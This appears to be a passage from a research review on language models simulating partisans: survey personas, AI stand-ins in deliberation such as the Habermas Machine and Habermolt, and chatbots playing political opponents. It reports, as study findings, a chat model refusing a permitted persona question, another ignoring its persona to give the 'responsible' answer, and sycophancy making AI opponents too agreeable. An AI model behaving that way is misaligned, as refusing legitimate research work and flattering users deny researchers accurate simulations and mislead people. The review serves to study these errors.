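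The 25% of personas who follow politics closely have no such deviations. The 35% with moderate interest deviate in about half of the issue areas, and the remaining 40% in about four-fifths. This follows an old finding in political science that people who pay attention to politics are more ideologically consistent. One persona, a liberal and strongly Democratic man who rarely follows politics, is noticeably more liberal than similar people on regulating banks and noticeably more conservative on taxes.

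Two further steps adjust the answers. The first makes each persona more decisive by raising the probability of every answer to the power of 1/0.15 and rescaling, so a 60–40 split between two answers becomes about 94–6. The second shifts the simulated totals to match the real ones, either for the whole population or for each party separately.

Matching each party's totals corrects the partisan gap automatically, so it can't show whether the personas improved. Matching only national totals is a better test. The table gives the resulting partisan gap, relative to the gap among real people, for the survey described above and two others.

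| | Original survey | General Social Survey, 2024 | Survey on federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ordinary personas | 1.60 | 1.18 | 1.52 |
| Qwen, personas with deviations | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, ordinary personas | 1.94 | 1.48 | 1.78 |
| Gemma, personas with deviations | 1.15 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

The correction worked well on the survey that the researchers used to tune it. On the other two surveys, it made the gap between the parties 17% to 35% too small. A pollster without recent figures for each party couldn't tell whether the correction had worked or gone too far.

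The method did better on the relationships between issues. With each party's totals matched and reliability held at 90% of the human level, it had the lowest error for both models on all three surveys. On the original survey with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people, so it removed about half of the alternative's excess error. On the spending survey with Gemma, it removed less than a fifth, and that advantage could easily be due to chance.

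The gain comes mainly from giving people stable disagreements with their party, and which people have them matters less. Replacing the additions with hobbies and routines raised Qwen's error from 1.68 to 2.10, so a longer prompt wasn't enough. Michailidis and colleagues' sentence about soccer didn't help either. Removing the link between political interest and deviations slightly lowered the error for both models, though it also made answers less reliable.

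Models didn't extend these disagreements to other issues. When the prompt stated a persona's deviations in three areas, her views in the other two remained as closely tied to the rest as before. This fits over-determination well, because the model follows the views the prompt states and infers the others from the persona's party. GPT-6.1 Sol also applied each stated deviation too broadly, to every question in its area. With party totals matched, it did worse with the new personas than with a simpler alternative.

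For Qwen, Bang and colleagues got most of the improvement by shifting the ordinary personas' answers arithmetically, without mentioning the deviations in the prompt. The same approach did almost nothing for Gemma. Because the deviations are random, a simulated Democrat who disagrees with her party on taxes is no more likely to represent a real Democrat who does. The method can therefore improve a simulated population, but not digital twins, which are meant to simulate specific people.

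Simulated partisans also continued to overreact to what they read. In one experiment, a news-style message about a topic such as crime or health care changed real people's views on related spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The views of Qwen's ordinary personas changed by 0.64, and those of personas with deviations by 0.39 to 0.48, still about four times the human change.

### Does training as an assistant narrow the answers?

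Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, could plausibly make it give the typical answer for every persona. Kang and colleagues avoided post-trained models when writing backstories for this reason. They found that chat models kept writing about young professionals in tech-related jobs, such as a software engineer from Seattle who runs half-marathons and plays in an indie band.

Their other examples point to a different error. The chat model DeepSeek-R1 refused to say whether a persona would support reducing the number of polling stations in Democratic areas. In another case, a chat model ignored its persona and chose "never" because that was the responsible answer. Such responses would either remove simulated partisans from the sample or make them look more committed to democratic rules than real ones. Post-training might therefore exaggerate partisans' extremity on some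 questions and understate it on others.

These are examples without counts or a controlled comparison. The trait ratings don't provide a controlled comparison between GPT-4o and the base models either, because GPT-4o also received expert notes and different instructions. Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others in which training on human feedback made models' answers less diverse than an earlier stage of training had, but they say this doesn't establish the cause of the narrow answers in their own data. Jeoung and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Llama 2 was too small, and its results too erratic, to settle the question.

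A proper test would give the same personas and questions to one model before and after post-training, and compare the partisan gap, the diversity within each party and ideological consistency. It would also have to include every question twice, because a base model that answers partly at random would otherwise appear diverse.

The best-supported cause so far is the prompt. Typical persona prompts omit where a person disagrees with her party, and models don't add such disagreements on their own. Including disagreements in the prompt reduces the exaggeration, even when they are chosen at random, but including hobbies does not. It is not yet known why models leave disagreements out. Possible explanations are post-training, too much training text written by committed partisans, and the representativeness heuristic. The last two remain untested because none of these attempts changed the training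 text or checked whether a model's answers about Republicans change when it compares Republicans with a different group.

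## AI stand-ins in political deliberation

Some researchers now want models similar to those that simulate survey respondents to act as AI stand-ins, which state positions or give consent on behalf of a particular person in a collective decision. If a stand-in exaggerates the person's views, the group may give up on a compromise she would have accepted, or settle on something she would have refused. When a synthetic survey respondent is too extreme, by comparison, a pollster publishes a wrong number, which a survey of real people can correct.

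An AI mediator reads what participants have written and proposes wording that they might all support. If it misreads them, they are there to say so. A stand-in predicts what an absent person would say, so only someone who already knows that person's views can spot an error. The distinction is less clear in real systems, because a mediator may also predict people's reactions when it selects what to show them.

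### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, is a mediator of this kind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round on one question took about 15 minutes:

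1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, reads each participant's opinion and predicts how she would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows people the winner or the best few.
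5. Participants rank the statements they see and write critiques of the one that comes first.
6. The two models produce revised statements from the critiques, and participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The AI mediator stands in for people only when it predicts their rankings of candidate statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a simulated election, with 32 candidates as an example. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed.

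Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator, who earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The machine's statements were also about 20 words longer, but people still agreed with them more after an adjustment for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer, but saw no difference in how polarizing the two kinds of statement were or whether they included the minority's view.

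Critiques helped as well. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so another 245 people ranked revisions made with and without their critiques. They preferred the ones made with them.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the share of a group on one side of a question from the share on the other, so a higher score means less division. A group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60 points, and an evenly split group scores 0. Groups became less divided after mediated deliberation, but not after exchanging opinions without a mediator. The machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers. The statements it wrote after the critiques gave the minority more than its share, even though participants moved towards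 the majority's position.

None of these results show whether the reward model exaggerated people's views. Suppose three people in a group oppose lowering the voting age, and one candidate statement proposes lowering it for local elections only. If the reward model treats "no" as a rejection of any change, it ranks that compromise last for all three, and nobody sees it. The group might still like the statement it gets, so a high approval rating wouldn't reveal the mistake.

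Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions made about them so they can correct errors. That would expose exaggeration directly, though few people will check their predicted rankings of 32 similar paragraphs. Showing each group one or two randomly chosen candidate statements that lost the simulated election would also help. If people often liked losing statements that conceded something to the other side, the reward model would be portraying them as too rigid.

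### Representatives trained on real critiques

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used data from the same experiments to train language models to stand in for participants by writing their critiques. Each model received the question, the participant's own opinion, the draft statement and, in some versions, further information about the participant. Participants still stated their own opening positions, which leaves less room for stereotypes than a prompt that includes only how they vote.

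Jarrett and colleagues used 1,332 rounds of deliberation to train the models and 330 rounds, with different people and questions, to test them. They define a good representative by the result it brings about, so it needn't copy its person's style or even every argument. In simplified form:

loss of fidelity = difference between a person's payoff when she takes part and her payoff when her representative does

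A person's payoff is how much she agrees with the group's final statement. The full definition takes the largest such difference across a class of decision procedures, but the experiment tested only one, the Habermas Machine.

The researchers measured fidelity in three ways. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each person's real critique. They had a much larger model compare the simulated critiques and the resulting statements with the real ones. They also used another model to predict how much each person would agree with the final statement, once with her real critique and once with the simulated one.

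Training helped on all three measures. Untrained models clearly lowered predicted agreement with the final statements, while trained models lowered it little or not at all. Replacing one person's critique made less difference than replacing everyone's, probably because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ from the rest.

That tendency makes the test poor at detecting exaggeration. If a representative wrote a furious critique on behalf of a mildly doubtful person and the mediator ignored it, the final statement would stay the same and the representative would count as faithful. The same critique would shift the outcome in a procedure that averaged positions. A language model also predicts the level of agreement, and it could share the representative's stereotypes.

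In one published example, models both overstated and understated a participant's objections. The participant agreed that some wealth tax should be mandatory but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger untrained model's reply questioned why the tax should exist at all. The smaller trained model's reply simply endorsed the draft and praised its nuance. The larger trained model's reply came closest to the participant's view, agreeing with the draft but warning that a severe tax would make people leave.

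Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't ask participants whether these critiques represented them. Participants had rated their agreement with a position on each question before writing anything, so a simple check would be to have the representatives predict those ratings and see whether the predictions were further from the middle than the real ones. Jarrett and colleagues intend the representatives for simulations that help design better procedures, and say they don't advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

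### Habermolt's absent users

Habermolt, a public website described by Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) in *HABERMOLT*, lets AI agents deliberate while their users are away. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a file the platform calls its memory. Users can also have their agent interview them about a topic before it takes part in a deliberation. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The platform then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a form of ranked-choice voting.

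By the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using a score where 1 means two texts are as alike as possible.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By agents that users ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
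| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, theirs were slightly more like everyone else's (correlation 0.15). Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view of a topic was replacing what the agent knew about its user. The comparison with interview-based opinions is suggestive, but it includes only 33 of them, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

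The Habermolt study didn't measure whether agents exaggerate the distance between two camps, which is a different error from sameness across all users. The two errors could occur together if agents had one stock opinion for each side, but an average over a whole deliberation can't show that. Detecting this would require a separate calculation for each camp and a comparison with the users' own views.

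Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. Some may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. Every week, the platform emails each user one recent action that may have misrepresented her. A language model selects it by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory. This can catch an opinion that contradicts the memory, but it would miss an exaggeration in the memory itself. When a user corrects her agent's memory, the correction affects only future opinions.

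An unannounced interview would be a better test. The agent would write an opinion from memory, then interview the user on the same topic and write a second one. If the first opinion were consistently more one-sided, the platform would have evidence of exaggeration and could estimate its size from a few hundred users.

Automated judges are a weak substitute for asking users. Low and colleagues had two language models read each agent's profile and decide whether a group statement represented the user better than a simple baseline statement did. When the group statements were written with an instruction to be specific, one judge preferred them to the baseline 26% of the time and the other 87%. A platform that relied on either judge would get a clear answer, but the two results are so far apart that at least one must be badly wrong.

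Even accurate stand-ins that reach a compromise while their users are away may leave those users as far apart as before. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people's own views moved closer together during deliberation, but a Habermolt user may not know that a deliberation has taken place. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation.

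### Lawmakers and their voting records

Elected politicians leave far more public evidence of their views than most citizens do. In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used such evidence to build agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. For each lawmaker and policy area, a language model turned speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023 into a network linking policies to the lawmaker's positions and to the people affected. The agents then discussed 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

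Each agent searches its network and writes a statement of its lawmaker's position. The statement must match the lawmaker's actual vote on the proposal in parliament, so the model can't reverse her position. A mediator combines the statements of one party's agents into a short text, the agents comment on it, and the mediator revises it over five rounds.

The thesis examines whether the resulting text represents a party's internal differences better than the party's press release on the same proposal. An algorithm groups each party's lawmakers into factions by their past votes. The agents rate from 1 to 5 how well a text represents them, and a faction counts as covered if its agents' average rating is at least 3.75. If a text covers two of a party's four factions, its coverage is 0.5. The table shows how often the generated texts had clearly higher coverage than the press releases. The last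 column gives the correlation between an agent's ratings of press releases and ratings based on the same lawmaker's speeches about the proposal.

| Party | Proposals on which the agents' text did better | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
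| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | – |

The Centre's agents produced some of the best coverage results, even though their ratings were only weakly related to what the lawmakers said in their speeches. A high coverage score therefore doesn't require accurate agents. The comparison also favours the generated texts, because the mediator revises them to satisfy the same agents that later rate them. Gudiño-Rosero acknowledges that a press release has other purposes, such as making the party look united.

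The thesis doesn't measure exaggeration, and its correlations can't detect it. If the speeches imply ratings of 2, 3 and 4 and the agents give 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is perfect even though the agents' ratings are spread twice as widely. Comparing the spread of the two sets of ratings would be a simple first check for exaggeration.

Using recorded votes prevents the worst mistakes, but a vote shows only which side a lawmaker took, not how strongly she felt. Gudiño-Rosero notes that votes can reflect party discipline rather than a lawmaker's own position. An agent that has to justify a reluctant "yes" may therefore sound more loyal to the party than the lawmaker is. The best check would be to show lawmakers the statements written in their names and ask them to mark what they would never say. Researchers could also hide the recorded votes and test whether the agents can predict which members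 broke with their party.

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis recommends labelling these agents' output as simulation and keeping a link to the evidence behind every statement. The agents never cast votes, and the thesis doesn't propose letting them govern.

### Two people and two stand-ins

The damage an exaggerated stand-in does depends on how the group makes its decision. In a hypothetical example, two people stand at 3 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and each accepts any outcome within 1.25 points of her own position. The first accepts 1.75 to 4.25 and the second 3.75 to 6.25, so both accept outcomes from 3.75 to 4.25. Their stand-ins have the same tolerance but may have the wrong positions.

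| | Positions | Outcomes that both accept | Midpoint | Would the real people accept the midpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people themselves | 3 and 5 | 3.75 to 4.25 | 4 | Both would |
| Equally exaggerated stand-ins | 2 and 6 | None | 4 | Both would |
| One exaggerated stand-in | 3 and 6.5 | None | 4.75 | The first would not |

If the group takes the midpoint, exaggerating both sides equally does no harm because the errors cancel out. If both sides have to consent, the same exaggeration hides an agreement that the people themselves would have reached. If only one stand-in is exaggerated, the midpoint moves towards that side. The person at 5 is then 0.25 points from the outcome instead of 1, so she benefits from being misrepresented.

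In general, the midpoint moves by the average of the two errors, and two parties with the same tolerance can agree only if the gap between them is at most twice that tolerance. Here the limit is 2.5 points and the real gap is 2, so exaggerating the gap by more than 25% rules out a deal. Pew Research Center's digital twins widened the partisan gap in approval of Trump by 25%, though that gap compares the parties' approval rates rather than two people's positions. If the real positions were closer or the people more flexible, preventing a deal would take more exaggeration.

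The ranked voting in the Habermas Machine and Habermolt provides some protection against exaggeration. A stand-in that overstates how much someone dislikes a statement can't rank it lower than last, and the exaggeration matters only if it changes the order. Suppose two statements sit at 2 and 4 on an ideological scale. A person at 3.2 prefers the statement at 4, and so does a stand-in at 3.1, but a stand-in at 2.5 prefers the one at 2.

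Stand-ins can also be too moderate. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse a mathematical model in which a stand-in knows its person imperfectly and fills the gaps with a general assumption about people:

stand-in's expected position = λ · person's position + (1 − λ) · general assumption

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more about herself, which takes effort. The group adopts the average of the two stand-ins' positions. In this model, people with conflicting preferences reveal more than people with similar ones, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away from what she prefers. People with similar preferences can rely on each other to make the effort.

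With a λ of 0.5 and a general assumption of 4, the people at 3 and 5 get stand-ins at 3.5 and 4.5. Both stand-ins would accept any position from 3.25 to 4.75, but the real person at 5 would reject 3.5. Stand-ins that are too moderate can therefore agree to positions that the people they represent would reject. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't allow exaggeration, because λ can't exceed 1. The exaggerated stand-ins at 2 and 6 would require a λ of 2.

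### The case against delegation

The argument that exaggeration makes AI stand-ins unfit for political disputes needs five premises:

1. Language models exaggerate the differences between partisans.
2. Stand-ins built from these models exaggerate the positions of the people they represent.
3. In a dispute, the stated positions affect whether people reach a deal and what it contains.
4. The people represented won't catch the errors before they do damage.
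5. Stand-ins distort people's views more than the realistic alternatives do.

There is good evidence that many models exaggerate partisan differences in surveys, though some models and prompts make them too small. The bargaining example shows how stated positions can affect a deal, at least when a group averages the positions or requires consent. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

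Supporters of stand-ins can reply that training each one on its person's own words, instead of a party label, may remove the exaggeration. Jarrett and colleagues' results support this, since training on real critiques made simulated ones more faithful. So does Gudiño-Rosero's experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of these choices predicted others better than a rule that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. The models had learned some of the ways people depart from their camp, which an exaggerated stand-in leaves out.

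But more data isn't always enough. Pew Research Center's twins exaggerated many partisan gaps despite their detailed profiles, and longer notes didn't make Habermolt's opinions more distinctive. In Brazil, the models were more accurate for liberal and more educated participants. Some models also gave inconsistent answers when the two policies appeared in the opposite order, with consistency sometimes below 70%. If accuracy differs between the two sides of a dispute, the errors are less likely to cancel out, so the midpoint is more likely to move. An interview on the disputed issue is probably more useful than a long general profile, because it can show where the person disagrees with her own side.

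People could also review and veto what their stand-ins do. This would solve much of the problem if they did it, but fewer than one in ten Habermolt users ever revised an opinion. The stakes there were low, and people might pay more attention to a decision about their taxes or their school. But they would also have more to read, and a stand-in saves them time only if they don't check everything.

Even careful reviewers would miss some errors. People can veto a bad deal, but they have nothing to veto when the stand-ins at 2 and 6 report that they found no agreement. A person whose exaggerated stand-in moved the outcome in her favour also has little reason to complain. A review should therefore include the compromises that stand-ins rejected, and people should be able to question the other side's stand-in as well as their own.

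Human representatives also distort the views they are meant to represent. Party leaders present a divided party as united, and lawmakers vote with their party against their own judgement. In the comparison with human mediators, outside readers thought the human-written statements were more likely than the AI-written ones to express the writer's own opinion. People who negotiate for themselves can also misjudge their opponents, given how much partisans overestimate the distance between the parties. An AI stand-in with a modest error could improve on some of this.

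The reply is fair, but it means AI delegates have to be compared with human ones, and none of these studies gives the same person both. A measure of average error would also miss some differences between them. Voters can remove a politician who misrepresents them, and different politicians make different mistakes. If thousands of people use the same model, one mistake can affect all their stand-ins at once. The identical openings on Habermolt show how easily that can happen.

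### What researchers have observed so far

No study described here shows that a group made a worse decision because its stand-ins exaggerated. The closest evidence is from Jarrett and colleagues, whose untrained representatives led to statements with lower predicted agreement. But a model estimated that agreement, and the representatives' critiques could have been inaccurate in any direction. Habermolt offers direct evidence that opinions were too similar and that users rarely corrected them. The Swiss agents matched lawmakers' speeches much better for some parties than for others. These results show failures of representation, but they don't measure exaggeration.

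The claim that exaggeration hides agreements or shifts them towards one side is an inference from survey errors and from arithmetic like that in the bargaining example. It is plausible enough to justify caution before letting a stand-in give binding consent, but it is a weaker reason to avoid using stand-ins to suggest options, because the people concerned can still reject a bad suggestion.

A direct test wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could recruit people on both sides of a local dispute, build stand-ins from interviews, and have the stand-ins negotiate without the people watching. They would then ask each person to decide on a mix of proposals that their stand-in had accepted and refused, without saying which were which. If people often accepted what their stand-ins had refused, the stand-ins would be too rigid, and if they often refused what their stand-ins had accepted, the stand-ins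 would be too agreeable. Asking a friend or a party official to make the same decisions for each person would show whether a human delegate does any better.

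## AI-played opponents in conversation with real partisans

An AI can also play a member of the other party in conversation with a real partisan. Its mistakes can then change what that person believes about real opponents, whereas an AI stand-in's mistakes can distort a decision. If the AI portrays opponents more accurately than she pictures them, she learns something, but if it is more extreme than she expects, it could worsen her false polarization.

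The most extensive test is *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, which reports five studies of 3,960 partisans in the United States. Contact between groups tends to reduce prejudice, but most partisans avoid talking politics with the other side, so the researchers tested whether a chatbot could take the place of a human opponent.

### Are people more willing to talk to a chatbot?

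The first study offered 608 people a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration with the other side and time spent reflecting on their own death. The researchers varied the length of the reflection until each person found the two options about equally unpleasant. On average, they reached that point at 9.65 minutes of reflection when the opponent was human and 5.06 minutes when it was a chatbot.

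The medians were much closer, at 3.38 and 3.00 minutes. Most people were only slightly more reluctant to talk to a human, and most of the difference in the averages came from a minority who strongly wanted to avoid it.

### Effects on warmth

In the other four studies, participants talked to a chatbot that represented the other party. Warmth here means participants' rating of that party on the feeling thermometer.

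| Participants | Conversation | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Democrats and Republicans | 10 minutes on the environment | The same people beforehand | Warmth rose by 4.3 points |
| 679 Democrats | 10 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs, or a game of Space Invaders | Warmth of 29, compared with 17 in both other groups |
| 1,069 Democrats and Republicans | 5 minutes on immigration | A chat about cats and dogs | 67% chose to talk to a real opponent, compared with 61% |
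| 1,104 Democrats | 5 minutes on the environment | A chat about cats and dogs | Warmth 9.8 points higher afterwards, and 1.0 point higher a week later |

Participants felt equally cold towards Republicans after the cats-and-dogs chat and after the video game, so the effect doesn't come just from chatting with an AI or being entertained. In the immigration study, participants again chose between talking to a real opponent and reflecting on death. They had to do whichever they chose, which makes the result more convincing than a stated intention. But the cats-and-dogs chatbot had been prompted to debate and look for points of disagreement, which might have put some people off another conversation. The immigration study can't rule that out because it had no group that skipped the chat.

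Most of the warmth disappeared within a week, and the remaining 1.0 point was not statistically significant. Averages are a poor measure here because many participants had rated Republicans near zero. An analysis of ranks suggested that about a fifth of the effect had survived. When the researchers combined these results with a follow-up of the Space Invaders study, they found a small lasting effect, mainly among the more extreme half of participants. They hadn't planned that analysis.

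### An opponent built from a party label

The chatbot's first prompt described it as an American consumer who identified as a Republican or a Democrat, and told it to answer honestly and talk like a normal person. The prompt contained no survey data or positions on issues, so the researchers didn't match the AI opponents to real partisans. To check how far apart the two were, they gave the chatbots six statements about environmentally responsible consumption that the 500 participants in the second study had also rated from 1 to 5. Higher numbers mean more concern for the environment.

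| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Real partisans, rating themselves | 3.73 | 4.15 |
| The other party's estimate of them | 2.16 | 3.96 |
| AI opponent | 3.08 | 4.58 |

The real parties were about 0.4 points apart, while the chatbots were 1.5 points apart. Democrats thought the average Republican opposed green consumption, when she moderately favoured it. Republicans made a much smaller error and saw Democrats as more moderate than they were, slightly underestimating how much they cared about the environment. False polarization on this issue therefore came almost entirely from Democrats' misperception of Republicans.

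After talking to the chatbot, participants estimated the other party's views again. The average error fell from 1.68 to 1.05 points among Democrats and from 0.70 to 0.54 among Republicans. This result had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking about the questions a second time. The follow-ups a week later measured warmth, so it isn't known how long the more accurate beliefs lasted.

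The Democratic improvement makes sense because the Republican chatbot was closer to the truth than the average Democrat. The Republican improvement is harder to explain because the Democratic chatbot was further from the truth than Republicans' average estimate. This may be because overestimates and underestimates count equally as errors. Suppose two Republicans put Democrats at 3.1 and 4.8, and both then move halfway towards the chatbot's 4.58. Their average error falls from 0.85 to about 0.4, but their average estimate goes from 0.2 points too low to 0.1 too high. An exaggerated opponent can therefore make individuals more accurate while moving the group's average estimate from slightly too moderate to slightly too extreme.

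The chatbots may also have been milder in conversation than their questionnaire answers suggest. When the researchers had a language model classify the messages from the second study, it labeled only 1.5% as reinforcing a stereotype of the party. In one conversation from the Space Invaders study, a Democrat said she saw traditional values as closed-minded, and the Republican chatbot replied that many people in the party were working to find common ground. The simulated X users that Nudo and colleagues built from 30 political tweets were far more combative.

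### Opponents who agree too much

For the last two studies, the researchers rewrote the prompt to make the chatbot say it was a bot, acknowledge what was reasonable about the other side, admit where its own party was wrong, bring up shared values, and be warm and self-deprecating. Few real partisans do all of this in five minutes. Someone who enjoys talking with this chatbot may come to expect real opponents to concede more than they will, but these two studies didn't measure what participants believed about the other party's positions.

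The researchers think the conversations worked mainly by giving people information that contradicted their stereotypes, and less through friendliness. Their evidence is that a language model rated the AI opponents much higher than the cats-and-dogs chatbot on contradicting stereotypes, while the differences in empathy and friendliness were smaller and less consistent. But the rating instructions gave a Republican chatbot that endorses environmental regulation as an example of the top score, regardless of whether most Republicans do. A high score could therefore mean either that the chatbot corrected a stereotype or that it portrayed Republicans as more liberal than they are.

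Corrected beliefs also can't explain all of the increase in warmth. Democrats whose estimates improved more tended to warm more towards Republicans (a correlation of 0.22), but Republicans showed no such relationship, even though their warmth rose by about 3.5 points.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agreeable opponent can shift beliefs. The researchers asked 1,983 American partisans to describe their position on an issue of their choice. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that played a member of their own party or the other one, and the researchers randomly decided whether it would agree or disagree with the participant. The chatbot's position did not depend on what real members of the party it played thought about the issue.

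Before the conversation, participants thought that the other party's supporters were about 55 points away from them on a 100-point scale. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them reduced this perceived distance by 11.3 points, compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed. This happened even though participants, on average, rated the opponent below the midpoint for how accurately it represented its party.

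Kim and colleagues measured how far away the other party seemed to participants, but not whether those perceptions were accurate. The agreeable opponent was probably a useful correction for participants who had greatly exaggerated the distance, but it misled those who had been right. At least four weeks later, the reduction in perceived distance had shrunk to 4.6 points and was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

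Language models also tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so an AI opponent could become too agreeable without anyone intending it. Kim and colleagues had to instruct their chatbots to disagree, and even then 37% of the people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot didn't recognise that it mostly disagreed with them. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone may have hidden the disagreement.

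### Recorded voices in Agora

Basing an AI opponent on what real people said is one way to keep it from inventing a party's views. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a platform that does this to teach people how to find consensus. An AI interviewer first talked to 90 liberal, moderate and conservative adults in the United States about their lives and their views on the minimum wage and on whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones.

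A user of Agora writes a policy on one of these topics. GPT-4.1 reads each interview and predicts how strongly the interviewee would support the policy, from 0 to 100. The platform lines up 90 cartoon portraits by these predictions. Clicking on a portrait plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's recorded voice, with a written summary of their reasons. The user can then rewrite the policy and see which portraits move.

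In a test with 44 university students, some used the full platform, while others saw only changes in predicted support, without the voices or reasons. All could earn a bonus for writing the policies with the most support. Students with the full platform rated their understanding of other people's views at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the other group. Their policies also acknowledged other viewpoints more often, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31. Other differences, such as how specific and well justified the policies were, could easily be due to chance.

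Both groups' policies ended with about 70% to 75% predicted support, so hearing the reasons didn't help students raise the model's prediction. One student without access to the voices described adding words to hide what the policy meant.

Agora has a similar weakness to the AI opponents, because its lessons depend on predictions that may be wrong. The predictions matched 82% of interviewees' votes on the two original proposals, but nobody had voted on the students' rewritten versions. Students learn that compromise is pointless if GPT-4.1 exaggerates how firmly people oppose a policy, or that vague wording works if it makes people too easy to please. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and was frustrated that the predicted support hardly changed.

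The recordings can make a wrong prediction more convincing, because the model chooses clips that support it. Suppose an interviewee is torn about the minimum wage and GPT-4.1 predicts that she would oppose raising it. The user then hears only her doubts, in her own voice. Ravi and colleagues say researchers should ask interviewees in future studies whether the platform represents them fairly.

The study can't show whether Agora reduces false polarization, because it didn't measure where students thought Democrats and Republicans stand. It also couldn't separate the effect of the voices from that of the written summaries. In a non-partisan experiment, *GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese students either talked to a chatbot based on a discussion among Chinese students or read a document with the same material. Attitudes improved in both groups, and the chatbot had no statistically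 significant advantage.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* does not compare the ten-minute AI chat with a short text giving accurate survey results about the other party. Such a text might work as well as the chat, without the risk that the model invents a position, since telling people the facts about the other party has reduced hostility in experiments without AI.

### Could an exaggerated opponent confirm false polarization?

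None of these experiments compared a more extreme AI opponent with a less extreme one while keeping everything else the same. The idea that an exaggerated opponent would strengthen false polarization is therefore a prediction. A simple model shows when it should happen. If a person moves a fraction *w* of the way from her own estimate to the opponent's position, then:

new error = (1 − w) · old error + w · opponent's error

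The average Democrat's estimate of Republicans was 1.57 points too low and the chatbot's position was about 0.65 too low, so moving any distance towards the chatbot made the estimate more accurate. If the chatbot had been at 1.5 on the scale, moving halfway towards it would have lowered the estimate from 2.16 to 1.83 and increased the error.

Democrats' beliefs about Republicans' views on green consumption were unusually easy to correct because they were so inaccurate to begin with. On the election-survey questions that Jeoung and colleagues used, GPT-4 exaggerated the gap between the parties more than people did, so an AI opponent that portrayed its party as GPT-4 did would probably have made the average person's beliefs less accurate.

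The prediction also assumes that people learn as readily from an opponent who fits their stereotype as from one who contradicts it, which may not be true. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a disagreeing opponent didn't significantly increase the perceived distance from the other party among participants who recognised its stance. This is only mildly reassuring, because that opponent was polite and may not have been more extreme than real partisans. The effects faded quickly, but someone who regularly argues with the same chatbot would keep hearing the same exaggerated views.

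Which error is more likely probably depends on the prompt. A polite chatbot given only a party label and told to find common ground seems more likely to be too agreeable, while one built from a person's political posts or strongest dislikes seems more likely to be a caricature. Researchers could test how each error affects people's beliefs by randomly assigning participants to an opponent at the real party average, a more extreme one or a more moderate one. They could then ask participants to estimate the party's views, both right after the conversation and a few weeks later, and compare the estimates with survey data.

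Even an opponent with average views for its party would not show how much the party's supporters differ from one another, and leaving out this variation was the largest error that Dias and colleagues found. A person who talks to one moderate Republican chatbot could stop believing that all Republicans are extreme and start believing that they are all moderate. Talking briefly to several opponents, each based on a different survey respondent, could correct both mistakes.
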